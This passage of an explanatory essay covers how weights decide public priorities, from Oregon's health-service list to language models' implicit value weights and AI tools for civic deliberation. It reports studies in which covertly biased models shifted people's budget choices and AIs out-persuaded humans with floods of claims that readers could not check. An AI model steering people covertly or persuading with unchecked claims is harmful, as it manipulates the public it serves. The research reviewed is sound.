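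Treatment for schizophrenia, which is classed as a chronic disease, scores 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600. Treatment for mild sprains scores 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2.

The category weight alone can decide a comparison between treatments. The highest possible score in the nonfatal category is 20 × 30 × 5 × 1 = 3,000, so without a manual change no treatment there can overtake treatment for schizophrenia, however much good it does. If the commission had put schizophrenia in that category, the same points would have given it 960. The choice of category can therefore multiply a treatment's score by almost four.

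The Oregon Health Authority reports that the commissioners changed fewer than 5 per cent of the lines by hand under the new method, compared with over 70 per cent under the old one. This makes it easier to see why a treatment is ranked where it is, but it is weaker evidence that the weights are right, because the commission chose them partly to get an acceptable order. Nobody thought every service in the first category mattered more than every service in the second, so a working group met to decide how to mix treatments from different categories. It found that multiplying by a weight gave suitable results in most cases. Frisch expected politicians to work this way, altering the function until they could accept what it recommended.

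The new order also changed less for patients than one might expect from the weights. DiPrete and Coffman expected virtually the same treatments to fall below the funding line if the legislature spent an equivalent amount. A treatment that rises from 400th to 100th, for example, is covered at both ranks.

The list never controlled the budget as its designers had hoped. DiPrete and Coffman wrote in 2007 that the covered treatments cost about 90 per cent as much as covering everything would, because much of the most expensive care ranked high and the state always paid for diagnosis. Federal officials were also reluctant to let Oregon move the line up and cover fewer treatments when money ran short, so the state had to change who qualified and what it paid doctors after all. But DiPrete and Coffman credit the plan with extending coverage to about 1.5 million people by 2007.

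They also claim that neither patients nor providers ever questioned the integrity of the list, but they were officials still working on the plan and had an interest in saying so. The argument over disability has not ended. In February 2024, Terdal, a consumer advocate, wrote to thank state legislators for voting to support a ban on using QALYs to rank treatments.

### A cut-off line or a share for everyone

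A ranked list with a cutoff is a harsh way to use priorities, because it can cover everyone who needs treatment 587 and no one who needs treatment 588. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares this kind of strict ranking with a rule that uses weights to give every group a share.

If a shelter has 40 places for 100 families and 300 single adults, and families always come first, each family has a 40 per cent chance of a place and single adults have none. If the shelter instead gives families 70 per cent of the places, families get 28 and single adults get 12. A family's chance falls to 28 per cent and a single adult's rises to 4 per cent.

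Fixed shares can also leave places empty. With 200 places, strict ranking would house all 100 families and all 100 single adults. The 70 per cent share would reserve 140 places for the 100 families, leaving 40 empty unless the shelter had a rule for reassigning them. Moon and Guha leave such places empty in their model to keep the comparison simple, but they point out that many real systems reassign them.

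They applied both rules to figures from shelters in a large North American city, where refugees were more likely than other residents to be in families. Neither rule uses refugee status. If there were places for only 5 per cent of people and families always came first, 5.5 per cent of refugees would get a place, compared with 4.4 per cent of others. An official might see this as a gap of about one percentage point, while a person who is not a refugee might see that refugees have a 26 per cent better chance. Under the weighted shares, that relative advantage falls to 13 per cent.

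Moon and Guha chose the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 arbitrarily, so the 13 per cent is only an illustration. They argue that people without housing may judge a rule by relative chances, but they did not ask any of them. Their mathematics shows that when there is little to share out, a ranking can look fair in absolute terms and very unequal in relative terms, so officials should see both figures before they adopt one. It does not show that reserving a share for each group is better than ranking, because an emergency department that reserved places for minor injuries would treat the groups more evenly but let some people die.

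### School times, donated lungs and income

In 2017, Boston used an optimisation program to propose new starting times for its public schools. The goals included more sleep for teenagers, who do better with later starts, along with earlier finishes for younger children, fairness between groups of pupils and cheaper bus routes. School officials had set the priorities, and the program searched for a timetable that fit them. Families learned how the plan would affect their own school when the city announced it. Many protested, and the city withdrew the plan.

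The protests, often described as a revolt against an algorithm, mixed several complaints that call for different remedies. A parent who thinks young children shouldn't have to start school earlier so that teenagers can sleep later disagrees with a weight, and the city could rerun the program with a different one. A parent who can't rearrange a job or childcare may be pointing to a goal missing from the formula, which changing the existing weights can't add. A parent who had a few weeks' notice of a large change has a complaint about the process, which would still apply even if the timetable were the best available.

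Since 2023, the United States has allocated donated lungs by a composite score. The score combines how urgently a patient needs a transplant, how long the patient is likely to live afterwards, how hard it is to find a suitable organ, access for groups such as children, and the difficulty of transporting the lungs. Before adopting a set of weights, the organisation that runs the national system asked patients, doctors and others to compare these goals, and researchers simulated the effects of various weights. The public exercises gave the weights some authority, and the simulations let people object to the likely results while changes were still easy. Because each goal contributes points, a patient who scores low on one can make up for it on another, which the older system of strict classes made difficult.

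Weights in cost-benefit analysis can apply to people instead of goals. The usual argument is that an extra pound matters more to someone with little money, so analysts multiply each person's gains and losses by

weight = (typical income / person's income)^e

where e sets how quickly the value of a pound falls as income rises. If e is 0, every pound counts the same. If e is 1, a pound counts double for someone on half the typical income.

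Suppose the typical income in the town is £30,000. A new road would be worth £100 a year to each of 1,000 drivers who earn £60,000, but would leave each of 1,000 residents who earn £15,000 worse off by £30 a year.

| Value of e | Drivers' weighted gain | Residents' weighted loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100,000 | £30,000 | +£70,000 |
| 0.5 | £70,700 | £42,400 | +£28,300 |
| 1 | £50,000 | £60,000 | −£10,000 |

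The road fails the test if e is above about 0.87. The UK's *Green Book* describes this method and uses a value a little above 1, so an analyst who applied it would advise against the road. In the United States, the 2023 version of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on analysing regulations, allowed federal agencies to use such weights. After an election, the next administration reversed this in 2025. Economists can estimate how much an extra pound adds to people's satisfaction at different incomes, but whether public bodies should count that difference is a political question.

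### Who saw the results, and when

| Case | Who set the weights | When people examined the results |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's 1990 list | Survey respondents, through a formula the commission chose | Before the list covered anybody |
| Oregon's 1991 list | Commissioners | While they were writing the list, then in the federal review |
| Oregon's 2006 list | Commissioners | While they were choosing the weights |
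| Boston's school times | School officials | After the city announced the timetable |
| US lung allocation | The national organ system, after public exercises | In simulations before adoption |
| US income weights | The White House | Case by case, as agencies analysed rules |

Oregon's commissioners could easily discard their first list because no patient depended on it yet. Boston also withdrew its timetable before it took effect, but by then thousands of families already saw the plan as final. In both places, the priorities had seemed acceptable until people saw their results, which supports Lindblom's view that stated values are a poor guide to the results people will accept.

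Inspecting a formula early protects people only if the inspectors notice their interests. Oregon's commissioners knew that people who had lived with a condition rated it as less severe than others did, and they reported this to the legislature. They also spent months moving treatments that seemed out of place on the list. But they removed the survey weights only when a federal civil rights review forced them to, after the list was finished. A review panel that included wheelchair users and people recovering from alcoholism, and that could send the list back, might have raised the same objection a year earlier.

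## Whose values does a language model apply when it weighs policies?

In Oregon, people who disliked a survey weight could find out who had set it. A council that asks a language model which road to build also gets advice that favours some goals over others, but the weights may not be written down, and perhaps nobody chose them. Researchers have to infer these implicit weights from the model's answers.

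### How the weights get in

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. If the collection has many angry articles about rents and few about pension contributions, the model may learn to treat rents as the more pressing problem. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that as models get larger, they rank outcomes more similarly. They suspect this is because companies train the models on much of the same text.

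Most developers then ask people to rate the model's answers and train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, cite a study in which David Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 models. Models that had been through this training leaned left, while models without it answered inconsistently. The lean may have already been there, hidden by the inconsistent answers, so the result does not prove that the raters caused it.

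Some developers also write down principles. Anthropic trained its Claude models to criticise and revise their own answers against a list of them. But a principle such as "avoid harm" does not specify how many minutes of saved travel time make up for one case of asthma, so that trade-off depends on the rest of the training.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with a survey of about 95,000 people around the world. They trace a model's expressed values to its training, the wording of the prompt and whether it reasons step by step before answering. Most models' answers differed more from those of the closest country than any two countries' answers differed from each other, so these models did not simply reproduce one nation's outlook.

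Zhang and colleagues also say that a small change of wording can alter a model's answer, but an instruction to correct a bias may have little effect. Part of their evidence for the second point is weak because it comes from a test in which models predict which emoji belongs with a tweet.

Nobody at any of these stages needs to have decided how much clean air is worth compared with speed.

### Four models divide two national budgets

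Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked four models to divide a social budget of $390 billion for Spain and one of $1.2 trillion for Germany. The models were GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Grok-4 from xAI. Each model divided each budget six times, for 48 allocations in total. The prompt described the country's problems, such as youth unemployment and a housing crisis in Spain, and listed twelve areas of spending split into 72 budget lines.

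The researchers compared the results with approximate shares of real European social spending. Pensions and other spending on older people get 40 to 45 per cent in reality, but the models gave them an average of 15.3 per cent in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany. Measured from the middle of the real range, the Spanish shortfall is about $106 billion. The researchers had predicted that the models would give housing too little, but it got 8.7 per cent in Spain and 8.2 per cent in Germany, about four times its real share.

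They had also expected the American models to differ from the Chinese one, but Claude and DeepSeek were the most alike. The correlation between their allocations was 0.99 in Spain and 0.97 in Germany, while the correlation between Claude's and GPT-4o's was 0.80 in Spain. A high correlation means two models favoured the same lines, but the amounts could still differ. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6 per cent and DeepSeek gave them 16.4 per cent.

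GPT-4o and DeepSeek divided the money in almost the same way for Spain and Germany. Claude responded more to the national descriptions, giving pensions a share six percentage points lower in Germany than in Spain and health a share three points higher. Grok gave migration 3.4 per cent in Spain and 4.8 per cent in Germany, where the prompt mentioned more than two million refugees. Small differences between the countries are not clearly a fault, since European countries also divide their real social spending in fairly similar ways.

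Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, where housing gets more attention than pensions. But the list of spending lines may explain part of the result. Housing had seven of the 72 lines and pensions had five, so splitting the money evenly across the lines would also have favoured housing. The table compares an even split with the models' averages, using the Spanish figures for pensions and housing.

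| Area | Models' average share | Middle of the real range | Even split over 72 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 42.5% | 6.9% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 15.3% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 9.7% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 8.3% |

The models' share for housing is close to an even split. Repeating the study with two lines for housing and ten for pensions would show how much the list affects the models' shares.

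The real shares are also hard to compare with the models' shares because they leave almost nothing for education, justice or the environment, which the models had to fund from the same budget. Scaling both sets so that the five areas in the table add up to 100 nearly closes the gaps for health (31 per cent from the models against a real 32) and family (about 10 per cent against 10). The models still give pensions only 26 per cent against 49, and housing 15 per cent against 2.

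Six runs per model is a small sample, and some models varied a lot between runs. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health ranged from 7 to 24 per cent, so a ministry that asked only once could have received either figure. The study's statistical tests also appear to overstate how certain the results are. With six runs each, the statistic for comparing two models can't exceed 36, but one reported value is 628. The researchers seem to have counted every spending line in a run as a separate observation. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may divide the money differently.

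Better measurements would still not show that the models were wrong, because Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán measure bias against what governments spend, which may not be what residents want. Pension budgets reflect promises that governments made to workers decades ago, and a country that could start again might spend more on housing. But a finance minister who has to pay those pensions could not use the models' budgets. The prompt, as the researchers describe it, did not tell the models to honour existing commitments.

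### Conflicts between safety, autonomy and fairness

Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, asked language models which of two conflicting values should come first. The questions were about software for medicine, banking, marketing and streaming. The researchers screened 23 models and studied the eight most consistent in depth, running each prompt 50 times.

The models consistently put safety above human autonomy and transparency. They generally put privacy and fairness above performance, meaning how well the software does its job. When fairness and privacy conflicted, several models gave no clear preference in more than half of their answers.

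When the models picked the five most important values from a list of twelve, their choices matched those of 140 AI practitioners in an earlier survey. A representative sample of Americans had chosen performance instead of fairness. The developers' own values may have influenced the models, but the study can't establish the cause. On conflicts between values, practitioners and the public mostly agreed, and the models' answers closely matched those of both groups.

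Yamani and colleagues then had the models rank the requirements for particular products, such as a glucose monitor for people with diabetes. Performance came first or second in three of the four settings, although the models had earlier tended to rank privacy and fairness above it. The researchers report that 78 per cent of the positions were within two places of the importance the model had given that value earlier, but a random order of six values would come that close about 67 per cent of the time. Exact matches made up 18 per cent, against 17 per cent by chance. The preference for safety over autonomy did carry over to the products.

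Other evidence suggests that a model's stated values are a poor guide to its choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the values that ten models reported had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values behind their choices in realistic scenarios. People were only slightly more consistent, with a correlation of 0.41 among the 47 tested. A town that wants to know how a model would weigh road plans should therefore test it on road plans, and not just ask how much it values clean air.

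### Measuring a model's trade-off rates

Mazeika and colleagues measured models' values much as Frisch measured the Norwegian official's, by asking them to choose between two outcomes. They showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated each question with the order reversed. They then computed the scores, or utilities, that best explained each model's choices. For the largest models, a single set of scores predicted most of a model's choices, and fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

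To find trade-off rates, the researchers varied the quantities, for example the number of lives saved in each country. They fitted a curve for each country:

utility = a × ln(number of lives) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra life adds less utility than the one before. The number a measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives, and b is higher for countries whose people the model favours. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, ten lives in the first have the same utility as one life in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life.

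The formula can turn a modest preference into an extreme rate. If a were 0.5 in the example and the gap in b stayed at 2.3, the rate would be about 100 to 1. A model whose choices depended little on the number of lives would therefore seem to value people very unequally.

The wording of the question has drawn the most criticism. It asked which state of the world the model would prefer, without stating that the people in the other option would die, so a model could read it as a choice between two pieces of good news. When one critic repeated the test and stated who would die under each option, GPT-4o's rate fell from about six American lives per Japanese life to fewer than two. The countries stayed in the same order, so the ranking seems more reliable than the size of the gaps.

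The method also forces a choice, so a model has no way to report that two options are incommensurable.

Mazeika and colleagues asked the same kind of question about 150 US policy proposals and found that the models' political preferences clustered tightly on the left. They compared the models with politicians simulated by another language model, so the result depends partly on how accurate those simulations were.

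It is also unclear whether such rankings affect anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven newer models. One set of scores again predicted the models' choices well, with 92 per cent accuracy for policies. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to make an effort, the work won 77 per cent of the time.

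This is evidence that the rankings don't work as hidden motives. It is less reassuring for a council that asks a model to rank policies, because the ranking is then the advice.

### The price of an hour

The town's planner may need to put a price on travel time, and newer models differ on how much it is worth. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a user should accept money for a one-hour delay to an appointment. They varied the user's country (193 in all) and the offer ($1 to $25), and recorded the offer at which each model's answer changed from refusing to accepting. The October 2026 study includes DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which are newer than the models in the budget study.

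| Model | Average price in Africa | Average price in Europe | Europe divided by Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 2.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 1.1 |

These figures are averages over three wordings of the question, and the wording made a large difference for some models. Under two of the wordings, Mistral's averages for the continents ranged from about $9 to $18. Under the third, it gave $25, the highest price the test allowed, for every country. GLM-5.2's prices changed much less with the wording, but it consistently priced an hour in Europe at almost six times as much as an hour in Africa.

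The prices from DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 followed average incomes closely. Economists often value time by what a person could have earned in it, so this pattern is defensible. But it also means a road used by high earners scores better than an equally busy road used by low earners, which many residents would reject. He et al. take no side and note that there is no agreed standard of fairness here.

### Three possible remedies

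One remedy would be to make models neutral, but methods that pass for neutral can favour different people. For example, a model could put the same price on everyone's hour or set the price by local wages. Splitting money evenly over the 72 budget lines also looks impartial, but it gives housing more than pensions because of how somebody drew up the list. A model could avoid taking sides by describing the effects of each plan and recommending none, but it would then only be forecasting, and the council would still have to weigh the effects.

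A second remedy is for models to match a population's values, which current models do unevenly. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested nine open models on 59 countries, and their average accuracy in reproducing people's value judgements ranged from 54 to 74 per cent. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini with survey answers in ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the public, with the largest gap in Nigeria. In Japan it was less individualist than the public, because the models followed traditional stereotypes instead of current opinion.

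Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match a citizens' assembly that they simulated from census profiles. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions it wasn't trained on, but no real citizens had agreed to the assembly's positions.

Even if a model matched the public's values perfectly, somebody would have to choose whether to match the town, the country or the people who use the road. The model would also copy the public's mistakes, as Oregon's formula did when survey respondents underrated life in a wheelchair.

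The third remedy is to let users state the weights. This puts the choice on record, but a user does not represent the public, and a property developer could state weights that favour his own site. The model may also fail to turn a user's words into consistent numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that the dollar values models derive from a person's description did not fit one stable scale.

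A council can reduce that last problem by keeping the weights out of the model. The model would help gather evidence, and an ordinary formula would apply the weights the council voted for. If the council wants the model to make the recommendation, it can test whether the model follows instructions by changing the weights. Plan A should come first when travel time has a weight of 0.7, and plan C should come first when the weight is 0.3. A model that recommends plan C both times is not applying the council's weights.

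Neither step removes the model's influence on the scores. If it helps the engineers decide whether plan B deserves 40 or 60 points for clean air, its implicit weights can still affect the result. They can also influence the council's own weights. Experiments cited by Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán found that people who talked with a biased model moved their own budgets towards its position.

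## Can software help people deliberate without steering them?

A council can use a language model to help residents think through a decision without letting the model decide. The model might summarize what people have written, set out the arguments on each side, or represent residents who can't attend. People still do the weighing themselves, but the model's wording and emphasis can change the result.

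### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built on a language model from 2022. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom its designers credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Suppose five residents use it to discuss whether their town should keep cars out of the centre.

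1. Each resident spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The residents never talk to one another.
2. One language model drafts a set of statements that the whole group might accept. A later essay on the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, gives 32 drafts as an example.
3. A second model reads each resident's opinion and predicts how that resident would rank the drafts. The program counts the predicted rankings like votes, under a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting their support.
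4. The residents see the leading drafts, rank them for themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
5. The program repeats the drafting and the simulated election with the criticisms added. The residents rank the revised drafts, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

Tessler and colleagues tested a machine that writes statements for groups, in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question takes about 15 minutes. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as a human mediator and earned a bonus whenever the others liked their statement best. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest lead, and the mediators had some training but were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, but people still agreed with them more after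 the researchers adjusted for length.

The criticisms improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised version between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, revisions based on the criticisms did better than revisions that ignored them.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage of a group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60 and a group split three to two scored 20. The average score rose by about 8 points after people used the machine, but it did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Groups that preferred the human mediator's statement seem to have converged similarly, so the procedure may be more responsible for the change than the AI.

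The designers checked whether the machine ignored minorities. When a group was divided, the minority made up 29 per cent of its members on average. The researchers estimated that minority opinions carried 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. But people's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

### Agreeing on a statement without choosing a road

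In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández criticizes the values built into the machine. His main objection is that the machine is built as if agreement were the purpose of deliberation. By that standard, a discussion in which people discover that their positions are irreconcilable would be a failure, although they might have learned a good deal. He adds that the designers misread Habermas, who called consensus unattainable and asked only that people be open to reaching it.

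He also objects that participants never answer one another. They write opinions and rate text, but can't defend a claim or hear anyone challenge it. In his view, the machine takes preferences as given and looks for a statement that satisfies them, while deliberation should help people work out what to prefer. Finally, a language model generated most of the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could choose its own questions for the machine. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate.

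Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". Many participants in their study also changed their minds, which counts against the claim that the process leaves preferences unchanged.

But the designers trained the machine to win endorsement, and vague statements are easy to endorse. All five residents might accept "We want shorter journeys and cleaner air, and fair treatment for people who live beside busy roads." The council would still not know whether to build plan A or plan C, because the statement contains no trade-off rate. Unlike Lindblom's officials, who agreed on a sales tax but not on its purpose, the residents would have agreed on goals without settling on a plan. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that in large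 groups, a machine trained to win endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The council could check whether the residents agree on more than the wording by asking each of them afterwards which plan the statement supports.

### Programs that set out the disagreement

Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, present a program that simulates policy debates. The user enters a policy problem, and the program creates characters, each with a demographic profile and a system of values. They debate under fixed rules: an objection must quote the argument it attacks, and the other side concedes any objection it doesn't answer. If the debate ends without agreement, the program explains why, then shows how each proposal does by several standards, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

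In the town example, the report might show that commuters and roadside families accept the same pollution figures but disagree about how much extra travel time cleaner air is worth. The council would then know which weight it has to choose.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe three ways of running the program. One analyses a new problem. Another takes a past policy debate, limits web searches to pages from before it ended, and tries to reproduce the outcome. The third changes the details of the past case to see whether the proposals change, since a language model may be repeating what happened from its training data. The researchers report no success rates and no trial with policymakers. Reproducing an outcome would also be a weak test of the program, because the outcome reflects who won, while the program is supposed to represent the losers as well.

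*OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes OmouAI, a program that lets users join a debate between simulated characters. The user enters a claim and chooses the characters, who can be people with a stake in the policy, experts who argue only from evidence, or a devil's advocate who only attacks. Every argument becomes a point on a shared map and supports or attacks another point. The program labels each argument as a statement about the present, a prediction or a value judgement, and gives it a starting score from 0 to 1. Users can add their own arguments and say how confident they are in them.

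A formula then works out how strong the claim is. Under one of the methods on offer, a group of objections with scores s1, s2 and so on has a combined strength of

1 − (1 − s1) × (1 − s2) × …

and supporting arguments combine in the same way. Suppose the claim is that the town should close its centre to cars. It starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument at 0.8 and one objection at 0.6. Support leads by 0.2, so the claim moves up by a fifth of the distance to 1 and reaches 0.6. A shopkeeper then adds an objection about deliveries, which gets 0.5. The two objections together now have a strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the sides balance, and the claim falls back to 0.5.

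The shopkeeper can see exactly what her objection changed. Vasileiou and colleagues chose formulas that guarantee a user's argument moves the verdict in the direction the user intends, but this doesn't make the verdict right. Four weak objections at 0.4 have a combined strength of 0.87, which is more than one excellent objection at 0.8, so a user can move the verdict further by adding more weak arguments than by making one strong one. A language model also supplies the starting scores for the characters' arguments, and it scores a value judgement by how well the judgement fits the character's stated commitments. The model's own implicit weights could affect those scores. The mathematics supports the claim that users can contest the result, but Vasileiou and colleagues report no test of whether real users argue or decide better with the program.

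### Stand-ins for citizens

Other researchers have tried to predict what a particular person would choose. In 2024 Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo trained language models on some of the choices that Brazilians had made between policies from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, then tested the models on the rest. An early version of their paper reported that the models predicted individual choices with 69 to 76 per cent accuracy, and did better for liberal and university-educated people. The models were also more accurate than a simple forecast from each person's political orientation. At that accuracy, a town that counted such predictions as votes would get 24 to 31 per cent of the choices wrong, and the errors would be more common for some groups than for others.

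Later that year Joon Sung Park and colleagues built stand-ins from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The stand-ins matched about 69 per cent of people's answers to a long social survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers about 81 per cent of the time, so the stand-ins were roughly 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing the original answers. Part of the error in any such forecast comes from people changing their minds.

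In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) went beyond prediction by having AI agents debate in people's place. Each agent interviews the person it represents and then argues on their behalf in a group of agents. Another program drafts the group's policy and revises it during the discussion.

The researchers first ran 1,000 debates in which AI agents represented invented people and debated rules for large groups of cooperating AI agents. Every debate ended in agreement at the earliest possible round. Real groups seldom agree so easily, so the researchers instead had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, where more for one meant less for another. Across 5,947 of these debates, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes if that person's agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or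 spoke later. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those that ran on Mistral Large had the least.

Then 746 Americans tried three ways of setting a budget. They could personally debate with four AI agents, have an agent debate for them, or be interviewed by an AI that wrote the policy alone.

| Process | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Debating in person with the agents | 7.6 |
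| Sending an agent | 6.9 |
| Interview with a single AI | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure fits the questionnaire that people filled in after each process, but in the table's direct comparison, the agent closed only 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or just over half. No process included other human participants, so the study can't establish how agents compare with a real public meeting.

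### What a simulated resident has not done

The main objection to all these stand-ins is that a simulated person has not deliberated. People change their minds when they hear reasons, and a stand-in based on an earlier interview can only represent the person as they were then. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people who debated for themselves moved an average of 15.4 per cent of their budget between priorities, and those who sent an agent moved 13.9 per cent. The study had no group that answered twice without discussion, so some of this movement may be chance. But if much of it is real, the agents were arguing for budgets that their owners would no longer have chosen.

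A stand-in can't consent either. Even if your neighbour is right that you would lend him your car, he still needs to ask. Likewise, accurately predicting that roadside families would accept a new road doesn't mean they have accepted it. People an agent has interviewed have at least agreed to take part, although one participant told Anthis and colleagues, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". KITA AI and OmouAI use invented people, who can't agree to take part.

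The designers of these systems mostly accept this. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that their program's output is not a consultation with the population. Anthis and colleagues want agents to amplify human input, not replace it. On this view, a simulated debate only widens what people consider, much as a novel can, and its simulated participants no more need to consent than a novel's characters do. A council that ran a simulation before its public meeting might notice it had forgotten night-shift workers, and could then invite some.

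This is a good reply as long as real people discuss the question afterwards. It fails if the council counts the agents' conclusions as votes, or cancels the meeting because it thinks the simulation has already covered everyone's views. Even a simulation used only to prepare for a meeting can narrow the discussion. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that no later step in their program can restore a voice missing from the original cast. A council that trusted a cast without night-shift workers might feel sure that it had covered every side.

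### How far a program can move people

The reply also assumes that people can consider what a program tells them without simply following it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this with 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with a language model and then set a final one. The researchers had instructed some of the models to take a liberal or conservative position, without telling the participants.

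Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7. They added 5.5 points for veterans and 3 for public safety. Republicans who talked with the liberal model moved 5 points to education and 3.4 to welfare, mainly from public safety. About 54 per cent of those with a biased model recognised the bias. Their allocations shifted about as much as those of people who didn't, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

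The biased and neutral models used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, but their topics differed, with security and safety coming up more often in the conservative model's responses. In a separate task on little-known topics, even the neutral model moved members of both parties towards the liberal position on issues that liberals usually support.

Fisher and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, and measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against skilled people. In most of their experiments, a persuader argued for a British policy in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average change in agreement with the policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who chatted about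 something neutral.

| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

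The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the kinds of persuader, persuasiveness closely followed the number of checkable claims per conversation, which was about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people could barely tell when a partner had made things up.

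When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a council may vote the day after a debate, before the effect has had months to fade. The participants were paid volunteers who heard only one side, so the figures may not hold for a public meeting where opponents can respond.

### Speaker, summariser, moderator

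An AI that speaks for one side of a debate over the town's roads should therefore face the same limits on length and speed as everyone else. Disclosure would not be enough, because half of Fisher's participants noticed the bias and still shifted their views, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive. The council could also give each side an equally capable AI, but the supplier would still have some power because it can decide what its model will and won't argue. Somebody would need to check the claims before the debate, since the audience probably won't catch the false ones.

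A summariser's influence is less obvious because it seems only to report. Tessler and colleagues looked for this influence in a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the Habermas Machine. Opinion shifted on several issues, with support for reducing the prison population, for example, rising from 60 to 75 per cent. The researchers found no clear sign that groups had followed a slant in the machine's statements, but they checked only whether a statement leaned towards "agree" or "disagree". A summary can be balanced on that scale and still leave out concerns about noise, or mention safety three times and asthma once. Such differences in emphasis are closer to how the models in Fisher's experiment differed. Residents should be able to compare the summary with the original comments and object before the council reads it.

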